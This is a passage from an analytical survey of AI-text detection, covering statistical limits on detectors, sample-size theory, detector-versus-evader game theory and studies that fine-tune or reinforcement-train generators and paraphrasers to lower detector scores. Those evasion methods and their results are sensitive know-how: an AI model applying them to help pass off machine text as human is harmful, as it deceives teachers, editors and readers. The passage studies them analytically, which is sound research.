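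Detectors do sometimes flag base-model text. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram on 30 continuations from each of several base models. Pangram flagged 14 of the 30 from Qwen3-8B as wholly or partly AI, but only 3 from Gemma-3-27B and 1 from OLMo-2-32B. Larger base models tended to be harder to detect, as expected if better next-token prediction makes a model's text more like human writing. The higher rate for Qwen3-8B might reflect a better detector, but the prompts, written by an AI agent, also differed from those of Xu and colleagues.

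A base model's text can fool GPTZero or Pangram and still differ from human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of news texts by people and by base models, in which the human texts had more varied grammar but a less varied vocabulary. A detector trained mostly on the output of assistants may never have learned to use these differences.

### What the mark looks like

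Most linguistic studies find that tuned models write less like people than base models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human English overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study that found tuned models using present participle clauses ("smiling at the crowd, she left") two to five times as often as people do. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than a hundred times as often as people do. When three language models revised people's essays for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), they cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased the number of adjectives by at least 57%.

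Post-training usually makes text more predictable too. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and tuned models in 22 combinations of model family and dataset. Tuning significantly widened the gap in predictability between human and machine text in at least 18 of them.

The exceptions came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Llama-3.1-8B is also an exception in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), which counted em dashes and formatting marks such as headings and bullets in essays of about 1,000 words. Across ten essays, the base model used 4 em dashes and 28 formatting marks, while the tuned model used no em dashes and 5 formatting marks. So post-training can remove some features that readers associate with AI. Yet Xu and colleagues found the tuned version of the closely related Llama-3-8B easy to detect, so GPTZero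 and Pangram are probably using other clues.

These results don't settle whether a company could build a good assistant whose text carries no detectable mark. The equation for the tuned model shows that post-training must change the distribution of its text, but the direction of the change depends on the reward. Raters who disliked stock phrases could push a model back towards human prose. Xu and colleagues ask whether the marks are inherent to post-training or whether better procedures could avoid them.

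### Training on one author's books

A user can also make a tuned model's writing more like a human's by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a given literary author. At first, the models received only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time.

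Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. The fine-tuning did not reward evading detection. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

The fine-tuning that made the text hard to detect also made it better. Readers with creative-writing degrees had strongly preferred the human excerpts to those the AI wrote from instructions. After fine-tuning, they chose the AI excerpt for its writing quality about 58% of the time, and other college-educated readers did so about 70% of the time. In the EPFL experiment, by contrast, GPT-2's text became unreadable as the model learned to evade BERT.

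Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed clichés. Before fine-tuning, the trained readers tended to dislike the excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, these features accounted for almost none of it. Pangram must therefore have been detecting mostly something other than these features.

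Xu and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, to rewrite machine text. Both detectors still recognised the results. They suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service mixes in its own post-training data. The ChatGPT result suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, though the models and tasks differed. A model that paraphrases an AI draft may keep more of the draft's style than one that composes a new passage.

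Chakrabarty and colleagues tested existing detectors. A detector trained on samples from the fine-tuned models might do better, particularly since each model imitates a single author. But its maker would need samples from such models, which anyone can create cheaply and privately for any author with enough published work.

### Are newer models harder to detect?

Assistants may become harder to detect with each generation if base models keep getting closer to human writing. But companies also change their post-training between generations, which could strengthen or weaken the mark it leaves on the text.

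McGlinchey and Barclay (2025), in *Cat and Mouse*, asked models to write in the style of classic detective fiction and tested simple statistical classifiers on the results. Gemini's text became harder to detect when its version number increased by 0.5, but GPT's did not over an equal increase. The researchers suggest from this that detection may remain feasible even as models grow larger. Two small version changes with different results are weak evidence for any trend.

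A 2026 comparison seems at first to show a steady decline. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, used texts from 81 people who had written items such as condolence letters and wedding vows. For each kind of AI text, a classifier learned to separate it from human writing, using a numerical summary of style, and faced only authors it had not seen in training. Maier and colleagues also tested how well length alone would do:

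| AI text | AUROC from style summary | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| o4-mini draft edited by a person | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

The two newer models were harder to detect than o4-mini, but only they had received a sample of the participant's own writing to imitate. The table therefore can't separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of the sample.

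Maier and colleagues conclude that the classifier detected GPT-5.5 mostly by length, but one of their own checks suggests that style also mattered. A classifier trained only on Opus's texts, which length barely helped to detect, still scored 0.913 on GPT-5.5's. The two models come from different companies, so some shared style apparently persisted from one generation of models to the next, even when the models were told to imitate a particular person.

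Methods based on predictability may be losing accuracy faster. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, rewrite 38 passages by American federal agencies. Binoculars scored an AUROC of 0.37 and a related method, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.39. Both scores are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the methods tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the originals. When Wang and colleagues added 54 passages that older models had rewritten, the scores rose to 0.54 and 0.57.

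The prompt may be partly responsible, since the models were told to keep every fact but write in stereotypical AI prose. Text written freely by the same models might score differently. An AUROC of 0.37 doesn't mean that the human and machine passages had become alike, since reversing Binoculars' verdicts would have given 0.63. Jev, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of each answer to a question, did much better when Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced each text. Its AUROC was 0.94 across all 92 passages, although at a threshold of 50% it classified 24% of the human originals as AI.

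## The statistical limit on any detector

A detector that fails on a new model may just be a bad detector. Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well the best possible detector could do, one that knows exactly how probable every text is in both human and machine writing. Their answer depends on a single number, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. We can use this result to work out what premise 3 would mean for detectors if human and machine text became alike, but not to predict whether they will.

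### Total variation distance

For any set of texts, such as all passages containing a certain word, we can compare how often people and a generator produce a text from that set. The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference across all such sets. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. In the earlier example, a marked word occurs in 1% of human passages and 5% of generated ones. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, TV is 0.04.

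An equivalent formula adds up the smaller of the two probabilities over all possible texts:

TV = 1 − Σ min(p_human(x), p_generator(x))

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that a detector can avoid all errors only if the overlap is zero, which would mean the generator could never produce anything a person might write. A model that draws from its full list of tokens always leaves some overlap, so even the best detector sometimes makes mistakes.

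### The ceiling on detection

With its threshold fixed, a detector flags a certain set of texts. Its true positive rate is the probability that the generator produces a text in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person does. These two probabilities can't differ by more than TV, because TV is the largest difference for any set. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

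If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. More training data or computing power can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it.

The limit on AUROC follows from the same inequality. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The curve can't rise above the line "false positive rate + TV", and it can't rise above 1. The line reaches 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV, so the area under the ceiling has a sloping part and a flat part:

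AUROC ≤ [(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV)] + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at 1% false positives | Best accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |

A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.9 only if the total variation distance between human and machine text is at least 0.55, so the two must be quite different before any detector works well.

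The best detector may score below the AUROC ceiling. When the marked word is the only clue, the ceiling is 0.539, but the best detector scores 0.52. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of distributions leave such a gap, and they show that for any human distribution there is some machine distribution for which the best detector reaches the ceiling.

Another technical objection, which Sadasivan and colleagues attribute to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is that TV can never be small. Computers choose tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a short starting value, so a model may be able to produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A person would almost never write one of them, which would make the true TV large. But to use this difference, a detector would have to work out which starting values could have produced the text, and good pseudorandom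 generators are designed to make that infeasible. So even if TV is large, practical detectors can perform much worse than the limit it implies.

### Collecting more texts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the inequality from Sadasivan and colleagues, but argue that when a detector has a whole collection of texts to examine, the total variation distance in the inequality should be the distance between whole collections. For example, many posts from one social media account contain more evidence than a single post.

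Suppose that n texts all come from one source, either a person or a generator, and that each is independent of the others. The TV between human and machine collections never falls as n grows, and it tends to 1 unless the two distributions are identical. The approach is exponential:

TV between collections ≈ 1 − exp(−n · C)

where C, the Chernoff information, is a positive number that depends on how the two distributions differ. The approximation describes the rate for large n.

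The marked word is almost useless for judging one passage, but in 200 passages a person uses it about 2 times and the generator about 10. A detector that flags any collection of 200 with six or more occurrences will flag about 2% of human collections and 94% of machine ones. The TV between human and machine collections is about 0.92, compared with 0.04 for single passages. As collections grow, the overlap eventually halves with about every 87 additional passages.

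Clues within one text can add up in the same way. If a single essay contained 200 independent clues, each as weak as the marked word, a detector could classify that essay as accurately as the collection of 200 passages. A detector can therefore work on a few hundred words even if each word is weak evidence on its own.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether real detectors do better on longer texts, using 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs, with machine versions of each. The AUROC of detectors by OpenAI and ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 on the shortest texts to about 0.9 on the longest. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to classify.

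Two of their other results look too good. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six words. But with only 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences occur just once, so even two samples of human text would seem very different. They also reported that a simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when given two texts from the same source instead of one. Adding two independent, bell-shaped scores would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81, so the way they built the pairs may have contributed to the jump.

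### How many texts are enough?

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of texts grows with 1/TV². For a target AUROC of A, their proof gives

n ≥ (1/TV²) · log[2 / (1 − A)]

With a TV of 0.04 and a target AUROC of 0.99, n is about 3,300 passages. Counting the marked word reaches that AUROC with only 200. The theorem describes n as the number of passages a detector requires, but the proof shows only that n passages are enough.

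The proof also has a smaller flaw. It assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, but that detector is guaranteed only to reach the maximum gap between true and false positive rates at one threshold. Correcting this can roughly double the number of texts in the formula, but the number remains of order 1/TV².

TV alone can't determine the number of texts, because it ignores whether a difference lies in something common or something rare. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a better measure for this purpose, the squared Hellinger distance:

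H² = Σ [√p_human(x) − √p_generator(x)]²

About 1/H² independent texts are enough to bring the best detector's error below 10%, ignoring a constant factor. H² is always between TV² and 2·TV, so the number of texts can be anywhere from about 1/TV to about 1/TV². Here are three words that all give a TV of 0.04:

| Share of human passages with the word | Share of generated passages | Passages for about 94% true positives and at most 2% false positives |
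|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | About 2,000 |
| 1% | 5% | About 200 |
| 0% | 4% | 69 |

In the first row, chance variation in a common word hides the difference, so the detector needs on the order of 1/TV² passages. In the last row, people never use the word, so one occurrence identifies the generator, and it takes on the order of 1/TV passages for one to appear. Detection therefore gets much easier if a generator occasionally does something that people almost never do.

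A school may want far fewer false accusations than undetected AI-written essays. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the theory to such unequal error rates, using distances related to the Hellinger distance.

### When more text does not help

The many-samples argument suits a social media account better than a student essay. If an essay has five passages and the marked word is the only clue, the word appears at least once in 23% of machine essays and 5% of human ones. The teacher can't ask for 195 more passages written the same way. Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a single document when TV is small.

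A teacher can collect evidence beyond the essay, though. Schnell compares an essay with Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner can respond to each answer with a new question. Asking a student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example can reveal differences that don't appear in the essay. The theorem's limit then depends on the total variation distance between conversations, which may be larger than the distance between essays.

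Mixed authorship also makes detection harder. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses machine text in which a share α resembles human writing, and finds that the effective difference shrinks from TV to (1 − α)·TV. If half the text is human-like, the worst-case sample size quadruples. In the marked-word example, a collection that is half human-written and half machine-written contains the word about six times, and the cut at six flags it only 56% of the time.

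Real editing can be harder to describe than a mixture of separate sentences. The language models in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* changed the essays' arguments as well as their style. Schnell lists other cases, such as a person writing every sentence from an AI outline or rebuilding every paragraph of an AI draft. Before measuring TV, someone has to decide which of these texts count as machine-written. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that researchers have used vague and inconsistent definitions, which makes their results hard to compare.

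Texts may also depend on one another. A writer who has just used "palpable" may be more likely to use it again, so ten uses may reflect one habit and give much less evidence than ten independent choices. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by dividing a document into topics and using a number ρ, between 0 and 1, to represent how strongly a sentence depends on earlier ones about the same topic. They conclude that detection is still possible for any TV above zero.

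Their proof doesn't support that conclusion in general. It works only if

n · TV/2 > sum over topics of (number of sentences on the topic − 1) · ρ

Suppose that every topic takes up ten sentences and ρ is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.09·n, so the theorem guarantees detection only if TV between single sentences is above 0.18. Making the document longer by adding topics doesn't help, because it increases both sides equally. Detection may still be possible below 0.18. Schnell notes more generally that extra text can't hurt the best detector but doesn't necessarily bring its error to zero.

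Finally, the generator may change from one text to the next. If someone switches at random between a model that never uses the marked word and one that uses it in 2% of passages, the collection contains the word at the human rate of 1%. Counting the word then can't distinguish the collection from human writing, even though each model on its own differs from human writers. Changing how a single model draws tokens can also change its output a great deal. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 configurations and found that some reduced leading detectors' AUROC from nearly perfect to almost zero. An AUROC near zero means that the detector ranked the texts in almost exactly the wrong order, so they still differed greatly from human writing, but not in the way the detector had learned to expect.

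A more determined evader could try to remove the difference. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting can move machine text towards a person's distribution, given samples of human writing. With enough rewriting, the bound on the remaining TV falls with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so an evader with 100 times as many samples can cut it to a tenth. A detector may then need up to 100 times as many texts. However, their main result gives writers less freedom than they really have. It assumes that people choose among the same phrasings as the rewriting program, always in the same sentence order, and that one number describes human preferences across all prompts.

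### Is the distance shrinking?

Sadasivan and colleagues supported premise 3 with estimates of TV. To make them, they trained a classifier to tell human passages of 25 to 100 tokens from those written by GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. The estimates generally fell as the models grew, although one GPT-3 model, Babbage, was an exception.

But a classifier can only put a lower bound on TV. Garland gives this bound as 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy on an even mix. An accuracy of 60% shows that TV is at least 0.2, but TV could be 0.9 if the classifier is poor. A falling estimate may therefore mean that the texts have become more alike, or that the classifier is worse at finding the differences that remain. The passages were also short, and TV never falls when a detector receives more of the same text.

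Successful detectors provide firmer evidence, because their results rule out a small TV. Jabarian and Imas measured near-zero error rates for Pangram, which implies a TV close to 1 on the texts they tested. A humanizer defeated Pangram in a later test by Karr and colleagues, but this doesn't imply that TV had become small, since another detector might have recognised the rewrites.

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that TV will shrink because training is designed to shrink it. Next-token training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human and machine text, and Pinsker's inequality connects this with TV:

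TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If KL goes to zero, so does TV. Ganie compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the analogy isn't evidence that KL is going to zero. The inequality guarantees a TV of 0.1 or less only if KL is at most 0.02 for the whole text. Because KL adds up over tokens, the average in a 500-token text can be at most 0.00004 per token. Companies also post-train their models after next-token training, which pulls an assistant's text away from human writing.

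Evidence is mixed on whether newer models write more like people than older ones do. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 was closer to human style than GPT-4o. But *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared opening paragraphs from The New York Times with text from two groups of models, and found that the newer group had less varied grammar and vocabulary than people or the older group. The older models were base models and the newer ones were assistants, so post-training might explain the difference. Still, most people use assistants, and the text assistants produce seems to have moved further from human writing in its variety of grammar and vocabulary.

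*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of models as both writers and detectors. Second-generation detectors were right about 62% of the time on text from the first two generations and 58% on text from the third. Third-generation detectors did better on text from every generation, so the older detectors' lower scores partly reflected their own limits. But third-generation detectors were also less accurate on text from their own generation than on older models' text. The newest text may be closer to human writing, or its differences may just be harder for a language model to detect.

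### There is no single human distribution

All of this treats human writing as one distribution. Schnell objects that a child in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language don't write from the same distribution. A general-purpose detector has to separate machine text from every kind of human writing it might be given, and the kind closest to machine text may matter more than the average.

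Garland works out the consequences for a university, which would hold even if language models never improved again. Suppose 10% of students have writing within a TV of 0.05 of machine text. If a detector catches 80% of machine essays, then by the inequality it must also flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university instead allows a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to machine text is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

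However, nobody has measured how many students write that much like a machine. Garland chose the numbers to illustrate the false positive rates of 10% to 20% that some studies report. The same inequality also works in reverse. If a detector caught 80% of machine essays and flagged only 1% of students' own essays, then at most 1.3% of students could be within 0.05 of machine text. Low false positive rates in a varied student population would therefore be evidence that few students write that much like a machine.

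Garland suggests that the writing of people working in a second language may overlap with machine text, citing a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. In that study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Schnell describes a follow-up in which the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, and the rate fell to 11.6%. The rate fell because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and ChatGPT had made the wording less predictable.

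Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the researchers found no bias against non-native speakers. No detector could have done this if the non-native speakers' essays had largely overlapped with ChatGPT's. The errors in Liang and colleagues' study therefore probably came mostly from the detectors, at least for exam essays. A general detector has a harder task because it isn't built for a particular exam or generator.

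The variety in human writing can also help a detector that has many texts to examine, because a generator could match the human average on every measure of style and still vary too little from one text to the next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* therefore compares a model's shift in style with the normal difference between two consecutive pieces of human text, and treats a lack of variety as a failure to imitate people.

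Detection also depends on the assignment. Garland expects a 500-word summary of a set article to be harder to classify than a personal reflection, because the summary leaves both students and machines less freedom. A result about images suggests that the relationship between freedom and difficulty may be less simple. Aczel and colleagues found that detectors do worst when images are either very simple or very complex, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the data. Generators can learn simple images almost perfectly, while the extreme diversity of complex images hides the generator's mistakes. Detection is easiest in between, where the generator makes errors and the real images are regular enough for the errors to show.

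If text behaves like images, stock phrases and highly experimental prose could both be harder to classify than an ordinary essay. This is a guess, since nobody has run the matching experiment on text here. The difficulty is also relative, because Aczel and colleagues' largest detector was still accurate on every image collection.

### Are people starting to write like machines?

TV could also shrink if human writing changes. Suppose people start using the marked word in 3% of passages, while the generator stays at 5%. TV between single passages falls from 0.04 to 0.02. A detector that still uses the old cut at six would flag 56% of human collections, the same rate as for the half-human, half-machine collections. It couldn't tell from the word count alone whether a person had adopted the word or had used AI for half the work.

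Published writing has changed. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes an analysis of 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, which could be due to chance. Fırat Mıhcı, who did the analysis, founded a company that sells a humanizer, so he benefits if people distrust detectors. He argues that once journals publish AI-written text under human names, detectors and language models will learn to treat its style as human.

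*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reached a similar finding with over 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also had language models improve 3,000 human-written passages. The changes in the published papers largely matched those the models made to the passages, including longer words and less varied vocabulary.

The match suggests that many researchers use language models to edit their papers. It doesn't show that people now write differently on their own, which would make honest writers harder to distinguish from machines. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that even people who only read AI text could start to write differently, because people tend to match the tone of those they communicate with. It relies largely on earlier research on other technologies,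 such as voice assistants that led users to soften their accents.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. It used a detector to select sentences from 2025 abstracts that were very likely written by humans, then compared them with human-written sentences from 2020. A classifier based on style could barely distinguish the two years, with an AUROC of 0.549. One based on substance reached 0.752, so what researchers wrote about had apparently changed more than how they wrote. But the detector may have excluded sentences by people who had started to write like a machine, so the study could easily have missed the change it was looking for.

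Writers can also move away from the style of AI models. In Mıhcı's data, the share of abstracts containing "delve" fell from 2.75% in 2024 to 0.12% in the part of 2026 that the analysis covered. Authors may have begun to avoid a word that readers associate with AI, or newer models may use it less.

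## A fixed detector against a generator that adapts

If a detector stays fixed after its release (premise 2), evaders can find out what it flags and avoid it. This gives them an advantage that doesn't depend on how human their text is.

### A game that the second player wins

Suppose a generator can write in two styles, A and B, and people use both too. A writer who uses the generator picks one style. The detector's maker picks one style to flag, because flagging both would mean accusing every human writer.

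| | Detector flags A | Detector flags B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses A | Detector wins | Writer wins |
| Writer uses B | Writer wins | Detector wins |

If the detector's maker has to choose first and the writer can see the choice, the writer uses the other style and the detector catches none of the machine texts. If the writer has to choose first and the detector's maker can see the choice, the detector catches all of them. If neither can see the other's choice, each can toss a coin, and the detector then catches half on average. The two styles are the same in every case, so the detector's success depends on who can see the other's choice.

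Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the general rule. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first. If v is the detector's chance of winning, then

max over flags (min over styles of v) ≤ min over styles (max over flags of v)

The detector gets 0 here if it moves first (the left side) and 1 if it moves second (the right side). The two sides would be equal if the game had a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. This game has none if each player must settle on a single style, because the loser could always gain by switching.

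A player who has to move first can still do better by committing to choose a style by coin toss than by committing to one style. Similarly, a school could choose at random which of several detectors to run on each essay. That helps only if texts that pass one detector often fail another.

### When changing style has a price

In the game, the generator loses nothing by switching styles. Researchers working on spam filters dropped that assumption long before ChatGPT. Early filters relied on words typical of spam, so spammers inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which every change involves some loss for the spammer, such as making an advertisement less likely to sell the product. The spammer looks for the changes that get a message through with the least loss,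 and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through.

A detector's maker who knows how much effort evasion takes can plan for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then decides whether to change the input. Suppose a detector gives a machine-written essay a score of 80. The student who wants to submit it can lower the score by 10 points per hour of editing, and is willing to spend up to three hours to pass. If the detector flags everything above 70, about an hour of editing is enough. If it flags everything above 45, evading it would take three and a half hours, so the student gives up, even though the maker had to commit to the detector first.

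The lower threshold burdens honest students, because those whose essays score between 45 and 70 must now edit their own work or face an accusation. Planning for evasion works well only if evaders can't easily get the same scores as human writers.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute such classifiers for some simple cost functions, and proved that the general problem is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers' estimate of the cost function was well off. For AI-generated text, the important question is therefore how much an evader has to give up.

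### Who moves second

Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates, so a detector's maker doesn't always have to move first. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can write emails to get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will change. For one common type of classifier, Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides do at least as well when the classifier's maker moves second as when it moves first, which is possible because their game isn't zero-sum.

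Someone with a rewriting program can produce a new version of an essay in a minute, much faster than a company can update a detector. Until the essay is handed in, that person can therefore usually revise it in response to the current detector. After that, as Templeton noticed, any later detector can check the essay, and the person can no longer change it.

The evader also benefits from moving second only if it can learn what the detector flags. Makers of classifiers often keep them secret for this reason, but Hardt and colleagues warn that details can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, developed efficient ways to reverse-engineer simple linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data. Partial secrecy may still be useful. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives examples in which a classifier's maker does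 better by revealing a set of possible classifiers than by revealing the exact one.

### New models and models trained to evade

A generator can change because a company releases a new model, or because someone trains a model against a particular detector. Dalvi and colleagues drew the same distinction for spam. Ordinary methods for handling changing data assume that the change doesn't depend on the classifier, but spammers change their messages in response to it.

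A new model isn't designed to beat any particular detector, so it may be harder or easier to detect than the old one. *WaveDetect* (2026) compared detectors on EvoBench, a benchmark of texts from successive versions of the same models. The AUROC of a RoBERTa classifier changed by as much as 0.55 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by at most 0.04 across versions of GPT-4. Binoculars' AUROC changed by at most about 0.08 within each of the four model families.

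Gaps in training data may explain much of the trouble detectors have with new models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors built for earlier models often struggle with newer ones, but that detectors generalised well in both directions between some GPT models. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared detection scores with the release dates of almost 30 generators. One detector found newer generators easier to detect, and another showed no significant trend. According to the study, this does not show that new models are inherently easier to detect, because the detectors had trained on few texts from the older, smaller models. Once the study accounted for this, release date did not seem to matter.

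Training against a detector is different because every step adjusts the generator to make that detector perform worse. It also directly tests premise 1, that a detector's score can train a generator.

### Training on a detector's score

Nicks and colleagues had Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write two continuations of the same opening words. A detector scored both, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the one that scored as more human. A penalty kept the model close to its original version. The researchers compare this to one round of generator improvement in a GAN, but they never update the detector in response.

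Training against RoBERTa-large, one of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors, lowered its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 in less than a day. The model's perplexity on human web text rose from 8.7 to 9.0, so the typical probability it gave to the next human token fell only from about 11.5% to 11.1%. The researchers also trained models against commercial detectors, and tested each model on the others:

| Detector's AUROC | No training | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against Originality | Trained against Winston |
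|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Originality went from nearly perfect before training to fairly weak after it. GPTZero and Winston were close to guessing even before training, probably because the generator was a base model, so their results are weak evidence on whether training can defeat a detector that works. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the model trained against GPTZero, 0.57 in one table and 0.16 in another, at the same perplexity.

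In a test closer to classroom use, the detector Originality initially caught 89% of a chatbot's creative writing at a false positive rate of 1%. This fell to 32% after one round of training the chatbot and 23% after a second. If 100 of 1,000 texts in a class were machine-written, the share of accused students who are innocent would rise from about 9% to 28%.

Longer texts didn't restore detection. Doubling the length of the texts raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 for the original model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for a model trained against the detector. More text helps a detector only if it contains clues that the detector uses.

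Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a program to paraphrase machine text instead of writing it from scratch. The program earned rewards for lowering the scores of two detectors and for keeping the meaning. Tests on 14,656 machine texts used those two detectors and two others, Binoculars and MAGE, that had played no part in training. The threshold for each allowed 1% false positives:

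| Detector | Caught before | Caught after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (used in training) | 20.3% | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 38.8% | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

On average, detection fell from 45% to 2.4%. Ordinary paraphrasing, with no training against detectors, had already reduced it to 28%.

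These detectors are mostly old or weak. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, and Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two versions of GPT-2 and Fast-DetectGPT with another model of that era. Three of the four detectors missed most of the machine text before anyone rewrote it. Ranganath and Ramesh tested no commercial detectors, so their results are weak evidence about the ones that schools now buy.

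### More human scores without more human text

A detector's score can improve while the generator moves away from human writing. Perplexity on human text shows this in Nicks and colleagues' experiment. Its logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human and machine text, per token, plus a constant that depends only on the human text. When perplexity rises from 8.7 to 9.0, the divergence therefore grows by

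log(9.0 / 8.7) ≈ 0.034 per token

RoBERTa-large rated the new model's text as more human, but the model's perplexity rose, so by this measure it had become slightly less human. Perplexity also rose for every other model trained against a detector in the paper's main comparisons. The increase is small, but premise 3, that the difference between human and machine text disappears, requires perplexity to fall.

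An AUROC far below 0.5 can reveal a new difference between machine and human text. Winston could barely distinguish the original model's text from human writing. After the model was trained, Winston rated its text as more human than the human writing so consistently that reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.80. Training against a frozen discriminator had the same effect in the one-word example.

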